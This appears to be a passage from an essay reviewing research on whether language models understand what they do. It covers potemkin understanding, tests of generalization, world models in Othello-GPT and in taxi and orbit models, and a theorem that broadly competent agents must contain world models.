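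Another experiment gave models 500 yes-or-no geometry problems, such as whether three points lie on a line, and explained in each prompt how to check. OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% of its responses had both a correct answer and adequate, error-free working. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 80.0% and 69.0%. Qwen3-32B answered only 62.0% correctly, but nearly all of those answers came with sound working.

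To test recursion, Barman and colleagues gave five models a procedure for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but 39% of 35-digit ones. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%.

More surprisingly, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct written steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a 0 for every digit of the result, and its last recorded step implied an answer of 100000. It then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all lengths, it recorded the right carry only about half the time, roughly as often as if it had always written the same carry. The model evidently found many of its answers in a way that its written steps did not describe. Testers therefore can't conclude from a correct answer that a model follows a rule, or assume that its written steps produced the answer.

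These results come from fairly weak models. Of the ten in the abstraction and geometry experiments, five have about a billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 70 billion. Barman and colleagues tested none of the most capable models available, and they switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. The collapse on longer sums therefore doesn't show how the leading systems of 2026 would perform, though the commercial models from 2025 that Bie and colleagues tested without code also became less accurate as numbers grew longer.

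Tests of abstraction and recursion are finite too, so passing them would not answer Kripke's sceptic. They are still useful in practice because they can distinguish between models with similar scores and show whether a model failed to find a rule or failed to carry it out.

### Potemkin understanding

Employers and universities rely on finite tests of people. Mancoridis and colleagues suggest that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and a good examination checks for those. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Teachers don't need to check whether a pupil has learned quus instead of addition, because no pupil does.

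In their formal version, an *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if it is a minimal set with this property:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

Any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. The same is true of a language model if it can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. But if a model can misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, it may answer them all correctly and still be wrong about other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

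The argument applies when we use exam results to predict how a model will do on work that looks nothing like an exam, a prediction we make more confidently about people. It does not affect predictions about more questions of the same kind. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. Models that defined a concept correctly then had to produce examples of it and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. They failed 40% of the time at each task. They also had to judge whether given examples fit, and they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

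Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example of that concept. Averaged over nine models, the two responses conflicted in 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Inconsistent models are harder to predict than models with a consistent misunderstanding, like the 5-8-5 haiku, which leads to the same error each time.

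*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, criticizes the doubled figures and the lack of a human comparison. The doubling makes the classification result look worse than it is, but the post is wrong to halve the other two results, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled. The missing comparison is a more serious problem. Students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, and the argument depends on how much less often this happens to people than to models. Some of the tasks also look difficult for people, such as constructing a three-by-three game with an exact number of outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

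Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. The researchers also made the keystone stricter by requiring several correct judgments as well as a definition, and this only modestly improved predictions of further judgments. Both are reasons to doubt that the problem is just a poor choice of keystone. But the experiment didn't measure how often people fail, so it cannot show that these models, from 2024 and early 2025, fail in ways people never do.

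### Narrowing down the rules

Nobody refuses to use a calculator because it might compute quus. Forecasters can also ignore most of the strange rules that fit their data, but Bayes' rule shows that the data are not what entitles them to do so. Let *D* be a record of correct sums of numbers below 57. Addition and quus both predict *D* with certainty, so

P(addition | *D*) / P(quus | *D*) = P(addition) / P(quus)

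The record has eliminated other rules, but it has not changed the odds between addition and quus. If addition was a million times more likely beforehand, it still is. Any preference between the two must come from something else, such as their simplicity or what people know about how similar systems behave.

Kripke rejects simplicity as an answer to the sceptic because it doesn't explain what makes it true that someone meant addition. A forecaster can accept this and still use simplicity to choose a prediction. But a rule that looks simple to us may not be the one that training tends to produce. For Llama-3.2-1B, a method that worked only up to about 15 digits was evidently easier to learn than one that worked for any length.

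The way developers train a model can change which methods it learns. Barman and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-0.6B with added information about which column each digit belonged to. Accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training rose from 0% to 34%. The added information made some ways of extending the examples easier to learn than others, but it did not include instructions for adding a column or carrying a 1. Barman and colleagues point out that a substantial gap remained, but the improvement is just as important for forecasting, because it means that knowing how a model was trained can help predict where it will fail.

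More varied tests can also rule out some of the ways a model might fail on new cases. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 50% chance of having learned to add numbers of any length, a 30% chance of failing above 10 digits and a 20% chance of failing above 20 digits. Another thousand correct five-digit sums would leave these probabilities unchanged. If the model succeeds on a set of 15-digit sums, the forecaster can rule out failure above 10 digits, and the probability that it can add numbers of any length rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. Infinitely many rules still fit the results, but the forecaster has eliminated one that had a 30% chance of being right.

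Kripke's sceptic allows any fact as a reply, including facts about a system's internal workings, and raises the same doubt about each. Defenders of the structural position therefore may not escape the problem by looking inside the system. Researchers who find a mechanism for addition in a model have observed it on only a finite number of inputs, and they have to assume it will work the same way on others.

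Internal evidence can still be much stronger than a record of answers, because it connects a new system with familiar ones. If we can see that a program calculates *d* = ½*gt*², we can rely on long experience of multiplication in other programs. Language models rarely have parts that we know this well. Barman and colleagues used a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to read information from a model's internal activity. After ordinary training on sums, the probe could identify the last digit of the answer in Llama-3.2-1B only 13% of the time. Additional training on the structure of numbers raised this to 85%. But having more of the right information inside it was not enough to make the model generalize reliably. It got only 27% of sums right when the numbers were one or two digits longer than in training, and 0.1% when they were three or four digits longer.

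### When failure is misleading

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a common argument of this kind, which they call the *robustness strategy*:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
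2. The model fails on one such task.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, since the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Failure on new tests is often a good reason to doubt what earlier successes showed. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect cheating or memorized answers. That conclusion doesn't follow if something else explains the failure equally well.

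Linguists distinguish *competence*, the internal knowledge and abilities that a task draws on, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A person who knows the grammar of a language may still make mistakes when tired or distracted. Similarly, a language model may have a capacity but fail to show it because the task makes an unrelated demand. For example, models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". They may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they have no direct access to its letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight rather than with thinking.

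Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be able to count or not. If a model that can count would fail the strawberry question 80% of the time because of how text is split into tokens, and one that can't would fail 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model can count only from 50% to 46%. If tokens caused no trouble and a model that can count would fail 5% of the time, the same failure would lower the probability to 5%.

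Human errors are another reason for caution. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues think that both errors come from associating a question too quickly with a familiar answer. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason. Whether or not the riddle error shows that models can't reason, it is useful to a forecaster because it suggests that a model may go wrong on questions that closely resemble famous ones.

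Two further problems make the robustness strategy hard to apply. A new test may be so similar to examples in the training data that success shows only familiarity, and no one has established how different a test needs to be. It is also unclear how closely a model's pattern of successes and failures has to match a person's before we can say the model has the same capacity.

Someone could use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away every failure. We can guard against this by turning each excuse into a prediction. If a model miscounts letters because of how text is split into tokens, it should count correctly when spaces separate the letters. If it doesn't, the excuse has failed. The same approach can test whether a model failed because it had too little time to think. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links reasoning before answering to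 steadier performance on tests about what others believe. However, researchers can't turn reasoning off in some models, so it is hard to tell how much it contributes to their performance.

Which error is worse depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to use a model under fixed conditions needs to know how it performs under those conditions, and abilities that appear only under other conditions will not help patients. A company checking whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has to predict what the model would do under the most favourable conditions an attacker could arrange. The model may fail a test because of a badly worded prompt or too little time to reason, and an attacker may be able to fix either problem, so a single failed test is poor evidence that the model could not carry out the attack.

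## World models as a meaning for "understanding"

When several explanations fit a model's answers, defenders of the structural position want forecasters to choose between them by finding out how the model produces those answers. They claim that a system that understands a subject contains information organized like the subject, as a map is organized like a city, and that this organization causes the system's answers. They also claim that someone who knows about the organization can predict the system's behaviour in new conditions better than someone who has seen only its answers. Safety researchers and forecasters need this last claim to be true, but it could be false even if the first two are true.

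Defenders usually take this organization to be a world model. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) collect several statements of this view in *Beyond World Models*, though they reject it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one key to human understanding seems to be having "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, is comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent, and his main example is a small model that learned the board game Othello.

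### Three senses of "world model"

Researchers use the term "world model" for different things, and the board game Othello is a convenient example for distinguishing them. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

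A *state record* is information about how things are now, in a form that someone could read off, such as that square E5 holds a white disc. A *transition model* is information about how states change, such as that placing a black disc on D6 would turn the disc on E5 black. One theorem shows that, under certain conditions, broad competence requires a transition model. A *causal model* also covers what would happen if someone interfered from outside. If someone turned over a disc by hand, the model would still identify the legal moves on the new board, even if no legal game could lead to that board.

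A system can have one of these without the others. A photograph of the board only records its state. An astronomer who knows only that planets move in ellipses can predict where Mars will be next year, but not where it would go if something pushed it. Evidence that a system has a world model in one sense therefore doesn't show that it has one in another.

When researchers alter a model's internal activity and its answers change, they learn that the altered information causes the answers, but not whether the model represents causes and effects in the world.

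### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games made illegal predictions 5% of the time.

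To check that the model had not simply memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to the model's internal activity to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares, while a more flexible probe misclassified 1.7%. To check whether the flexible probe was computing the board from the list of moves by itself, Li and colleagues also applied it to a model with random parameters, where it misclassified at least 25% of squares. Most of the information about the board must therefore have come from the model's training.

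The linear probe failed because it was trained to distinguish black squares from white ones. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead distinguished squares belonging to the player about to move from those belonging to the opponent, and linear probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly. So when a probe finds nothing, the model may still represent the information in different terms. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven other language models trained on the game learned very similar features of the board.

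A probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square altered, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on that board. They counted both missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. In 1,000 cases with boards that could occur in play, the model averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions, scored against the altered boards, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that could never occur in a legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

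The strongest evidence here comes from the impossible boards, which no legal game can reach. No game in the training data could have shown the model which moves follow them, so it must work out legal moves from the discs it represents. The representation does more than record the state of the board. It resembles a causal model, though only for determining which moves are legal.

### Three tiers of understanding

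Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to defend a graded version of the structural position. They hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers by what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. The pattern reached its highest levels only when the bridge was involved. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influenced the model's answers rather than merely accompanying them.

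*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. Researchers have altered parts of language models and traced much of the recall of such facts to particular layers, which add associated facts once a subject such as the bridge becomes active. These facts stay fixed after training. Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as an example of a model that also tracks facts that change.

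*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The main example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For instance, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. At first the network memorized its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

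Researchers worked out how it did this. The network treats each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to a full circle. Adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other, and a total above 113 passes the starting point and lands on the remainder automatically. To choose an answer to *a* + *b*, the network gives every candidate *c* the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This is 1, the highest possible value, when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, however, a candidate that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as high, so the network adds up scores for five values of *k*. With *k* = 40, for instance, the same candidate scores −0.61. Only the correct answer scores high for all five values, though a wrong one may score high for some.

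This case also supports the claim that internal evidence can improve predictions. The researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the general method had formed before accuracy on new sums approached 100%, while memorized answers were still interfering with it. Someone who looked only at the test scores at that stage would have underestimated what the network had learned.

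Beckmann and Queloz's most complete example of principled understanding is thus a one-layer network with a single task. They describe large models, by contrast, as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working side by side, some general and some crude, like the two calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines to add 36 and 59. Even Othello-GPT has rules that apply only to particular squares, and in the last few moves of a game it seems to rely less on its record of the board.

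A crude mechanism may also override a general one. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly handles syllogisms by their logical form. But the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if it contains odd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms respond to the content and can outweigh the circuit. A forecaster who has found the circuit still needs to know when it will determine the answer. A single verdict on whether a large model understands logic would therefore be of little use, even to someone who accepts all three tiers.

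### Testing a street map with detours

A model can record states almost perfectly and still model the transitions between them poorly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests for this problem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

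In a simple game, players drop discs into two columns that each hold three. Each move is recorded as the number of the chosen column, and nobody may choose a full column. If the moves so far are "1" in one game and "1, 1" in another, both columns still have room in both games, so the legal next moves are the same. Checking a single move therefore cannot show whether a model distinguishes the two positions. Checking two moves can, because "1, 1" is a legal continuation of the first game but would put four discs in column 1 in the second.

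The theorem guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence like this is legal from one and not from the other, provided no state is listed twice under different names. By contrast, the games "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same state, so exactly the same sequences can follow them. This gives two tests. A model should allow the same continuations after different routes to the same state, and it should find the sequences that distinguish different states.

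Vafa and colleagues show why the usual test of checking only the next move can mislead. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of states. A model whose one-step predictions are perfect must have a perfect world model, but a model can make nearly perfect predictions without any world model.

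They applied their tests to models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east". One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were changed slightly to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes. For all three, the top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. The first model also gave the shortest route in 97% of new journeys.

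The other tests gave very different results. In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and it had to find its way from there. The percentages in the last four columns are the chance of a detour at each turn:

| Training routes | Location read by a probe | Same continuations from the same state | Distinguishing sequences found | Valid routes, 0% | 1% | 10% | 75% |
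|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied lengths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's own, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

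The detour results are good evidence that one-step accuracy poorly predicts performance under new conditions, but weaker evidence that measures of structure predict it best. There were only three models, and the ordinary location probe also ranked the one trained on random routes first. Someone who knew only how each model was trained might also have predicted that this model would do best, since random routes, like detours, put a model in places where no efficient driver would be.

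The same tests separate the two main versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games does well and copes with moves that researchers force on it. The one trained on championship games usually treats different routes to the same board as different positions, and it fails immediately when researchers change its moves. The claim that Othello-GPT has a world model is therefore true of the first version and doubtful for the second. Researchers can also apply the tests to general language models. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, solved every puzzle about how three people were seated, but when two sets of clues were equivalent, it allowed the same further clues after both only 21% of the time.

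### Orbits without gravity

People who understand something can usually apply it to a new problem after seeing very few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called the *inductive bias probe*. It examines how a model generalizes when it learns something new, whereas the probes in the Othello work read a model's activations.

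One of their examples is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. After training a model to predict legal steps, they tested it as follows:

1. Choose the world model to test for, which here is the walker's position.
2. Label each position 0 or 1 by flipping a coin, and give 100 sequences of steps the label of the position where they end.
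3. Train a copy of the model further on these 100 examples.
4. Use the copy to label sequences it has not seen.
5. Repeat with new coin flips and a new copy, for 100 rounds in all.

A coin flip determines the labels, so none is correct in advance. The relevant result is which sequences the copies treat alike. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a model that generalizes by position should give them the same label in every round. Sequences that end at different positions should often receive different labels.

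A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 0.48 for treating the same position consistently and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Its next steps were still always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 respectively.

The Othello results are more surprising. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on it scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not made the model more likely to generalize by board position. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When they trained a model further to output the board, it often produced one with some discs wrong but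 the right set of legal moves.

This is consistent with the work on Othello-GPT, because a model can contain a readable representation of the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it to learn a different task. The Othello scores also come from a narrow set of ten-move openings. But Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores were better at learning new facts about the board, such as which colour had more discs. This supports the structural position more directly than the detour results do, though the comparison covered only five types of network.

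In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's law or only how to predict orbits.

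Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output this force, using a small share of the true values as examples, and its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its outputs. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When they repeated the exercise with a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law.

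A search program will return a formula even when no simple one fits, so these formulas are better evidence that the model lacked a single law than that it had five strange ones.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, identified three reasons the model failed. The first was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The numbers that represent tokens start out random, so the model had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the learned numbers explained 86% of its variation, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. With distance represented this badly, the model could hardly calculate 1/*r*².

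Using ordinary coordinates instead of tokens avoids this, but errors then build up when the model predicts many steps ahead. It bases each step on its own earlier predictions, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

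Even then, what the model learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, it learned something like Kepler's geometry. Linear probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions but only about 90% of the variation in force. With two, the result was reversed, and probes explained 99.9% of the variation in force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the difference between them gives the planet's velocity.

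Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by having every planet orbit the same sun, so the model did not have to infer any masses. Their evidence also comes from probes, which show that the force is easy to read from the model but not that the model uses it. Still, fairly small changes to the inputs were enough to make a model of forces readable, so the original failure does not show that predicting sequences can never produce one.

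The models that saw more of the past also made better long-range predictions. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. So in familiar conditions, the models that calculated forces performed worse, even though their method is closer to real physics. Liu and colleagues speculate that this method would do better in conditions far from the training data. One way to check is to test the models on a planet that has been pushed into a new orbit. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should make wrong predictions until all of those positions come from after the push, while a model that calculates forces from the last two should recover almost at once.

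### What the structural hypothesis added

Each of these tests checks a prediction about new cases. If the taxi model has a coherent map, it will recover from a wrong turn. If the walker model generalizes by position, it will give the same label to two routes that end at the same position. The taxi tests, apart from the location probe, use only a model's outputs. A defender of the prediction-only position can therefore accept every result and point out that nobody had to decide whether the model understands Manhattan.

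But the researchers used the idea of a world model to decide which cases to try. Someone who asks whether the model tracks its location will think to compare two routes that end at the same corner. This approach also has the advantage that researchers don't need to know what shortcut a model is using. Vafa and colleagues worked out what any taxi model with a correct map would do and looked for departures from it, whereas Niven and Kao had to notice the cue words BERT relied on before they could remove them.

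Vafa and colleagues use measures that require a complete list of states and rules, which exists for a board game but not for, say, running a hospital. They acknowledge this limit in both studies. Where nobody can write down the true states, testers have to use partial requirements, such as the rule that A + B and B + A should give the same answer.

*LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) took partial requirements for a world model from psychology, where researchers use pulley systems to study how people imagine machines. Robertson and Wolff gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, written instructions for drawing pulley systems and asked how much each system multiplied the user's force. The models were exactly right only 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible answers. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, which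 suggested that the models were mostly counting pulleys.

In the next test, the models chose between a working system and a jumble of the same parts, so counting could not explain their fairly good score of 0.8 out of 1. In the last test, the parts of the false system were connected but passed no force to the weight, and the score fell to 0.46, which Robertson and Wolff interpret as guessing. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The sequence of tests is still instructive because each result narrowed down which aspects of a pulley system the models represented and suggested where they would fail next.

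### The domino computer

Even a perfect world model might not be enough for understanding. Gupta and Pruthi argue this with a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up shortly after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips over the first. Falling dominoes carry signals around a large network that tries possible divisors. The dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall if the network finds a divisor, and those in a "prime stretch" fall if it doesn't.

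Suppose someone asks why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A system that tracks every domino and knows how each one knocks over the next can answer that the neighbouring dominoes never fell, and can explain those the same way, back to the start. That answer is true, but it leaves out the explanation a person would give, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that a system could have a complete world model and still not understand what it was modelling. They make similar arguments about mathematics, where a person can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

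A defender of the theory could reply that the system was modelling the wrong states, and that it could give the better explanation if its world model included "the input is prime" as well as the positions of the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and answer that it makes the theory impossible to refute. Whenever a world model fails to account for some kind of understanding, defenders can add another abstract state, until the theory is only that a system understands if we put understanding into its states.

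That criticism is fair if people add states after seeing a failure, but much weaker if they first name the state and work out what it predicts. A system that represents whether the input is prime should immediately predict that the divisor stretch will fall for 642 dominoes and stay standing for 643. It should make the same predictions about a prime-testing computer made of water pipes, which it has never simulated. A system that only follows dominoes would have to work through each case from the beginning, and it couldn't predict anything about the pipes until someone described them. Researchers could test whether a model generalizes in this way by using the inductive bias probe with labels that depend only on whether a number is prime.

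Someone without the explanation can still predict one domino computer perfectly by simulating every domino; it only takes longer. Developers are in a similar position with a language model. They have all its parameters and can calculate its response to any particular input, but they usually lack a short description, comparable to "641 is prime", that would let them predict what the model will do on inputs they have not run.

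## When broad competence requires a world model

The taxi and orbit models did well at their usual tasks despite having flawed world models, so success at one task is weak evidence of a good one. Success at a wide range of tasks might be stronger evidence. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that intelligent behaviour needs internal models. He proposed that the world is its own best model, because an agent can look at its surroundings and react to them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must learn a model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. Anyone who can question such an agent can calculate from its choices how its environment works.

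The theorem links the two positions. Its premise is about how well an agent performs, the focus of the prediction-only position, and its conclusion is about the information the agent contains, which is more relevant to the structural position.

### Environment, goals and failure rate

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with *transition probability* *P*. If a closed door opens 70% of the time when a warehouse robot pushes it, then *P* = 0.7 for that state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues assume that these probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees which state it is in. They also assume that the agent makes the same choice whenever it has the same goal and history.

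A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth* *n* is the number of sub-goals. Each sub-goal requires a certain action or state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences, and its depth is then the length of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

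The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × chance of success under the best policy

If the best policy completes a repair 80% of the time and δ is 0.5, the agent must complete it at least 40% of the time.

A world model here is a transition model, which consists of an estimate of every transition probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines such estimates, and that each one satisfies

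error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with *P* = 0.5, an agent with no failures up to depth 51 has an error of at most √(0.5/50), or 0.10. These are the limits for other agents:

| Failure rate δ | *n* = 51 | *n* = 201 | *n* = 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.032 |

Goal depth matters more than reliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy must still contain an accurate world model if it maintains that ratio on very deep goals.

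The bound is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, an agent with no failures up to depth 201 can still have an error about as large as *P* itself. The agent could treat an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts as impossible, and safety researchers often care most about such accidents.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof offers the agent bets about one transition at a time. To find out how often the door opens, someone picks a number *k* and gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

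- turn on a green light, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- turn on a red light, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times

The robot can turn on only one light first, so its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the door opens 70% of the time, ten pushes have a 35% chance of producing at most six openings and a 62% chance of producing at most seven. The best policy therefore chooses red when *k* is 6 and switches to green when *k* is 7. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the door opens. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. Choosing the light adds one more to the 20 sub-goals for the pushes, so this goal has a depth of 21.

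A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. When *k* is 5, green succeeds 15% of the time and red 85%, so the robot must choose red. When *k* is 8, the percentages are almost exactly reversed, so it must choose green. The robot therefore switches when *k* is 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

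The robot's first action shows which bet it has chosen, so nobody has to watch it push the door. The robot also only has to be competent at a small set of bets like these, not at every possible goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that even simpler bets are enough. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on the door opening three times in a row than on it failing to open on a single try, but would rather bet on that single failure than on four openings in a row. If *P* is the probability that the door opens, then *P*³ ≥ 1 − *P* ≥ *P*⁴, so *P* is between 0.68 and 0.72.

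### One-step agents and the good regulator theorem

The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A robot that wants the door open after its very next action needs to know only which action is most likely to open it. It would push rather than knock if pushing worked 70% of the time and knocking 10%, and it would do the same if the figures were 20% and 5%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind provide no information about the size of any transition probability. The same choices would also be perfect in an environment where every action had the same probability of success, whatever that probability was.

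The theorem requires an agent that can pursue many different goals. The policy of an agent with a single long-term aim contains only a little information about its environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for one fixed reward contains *N* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *N* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. An environment of that size can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits could not specify them all with any precision.

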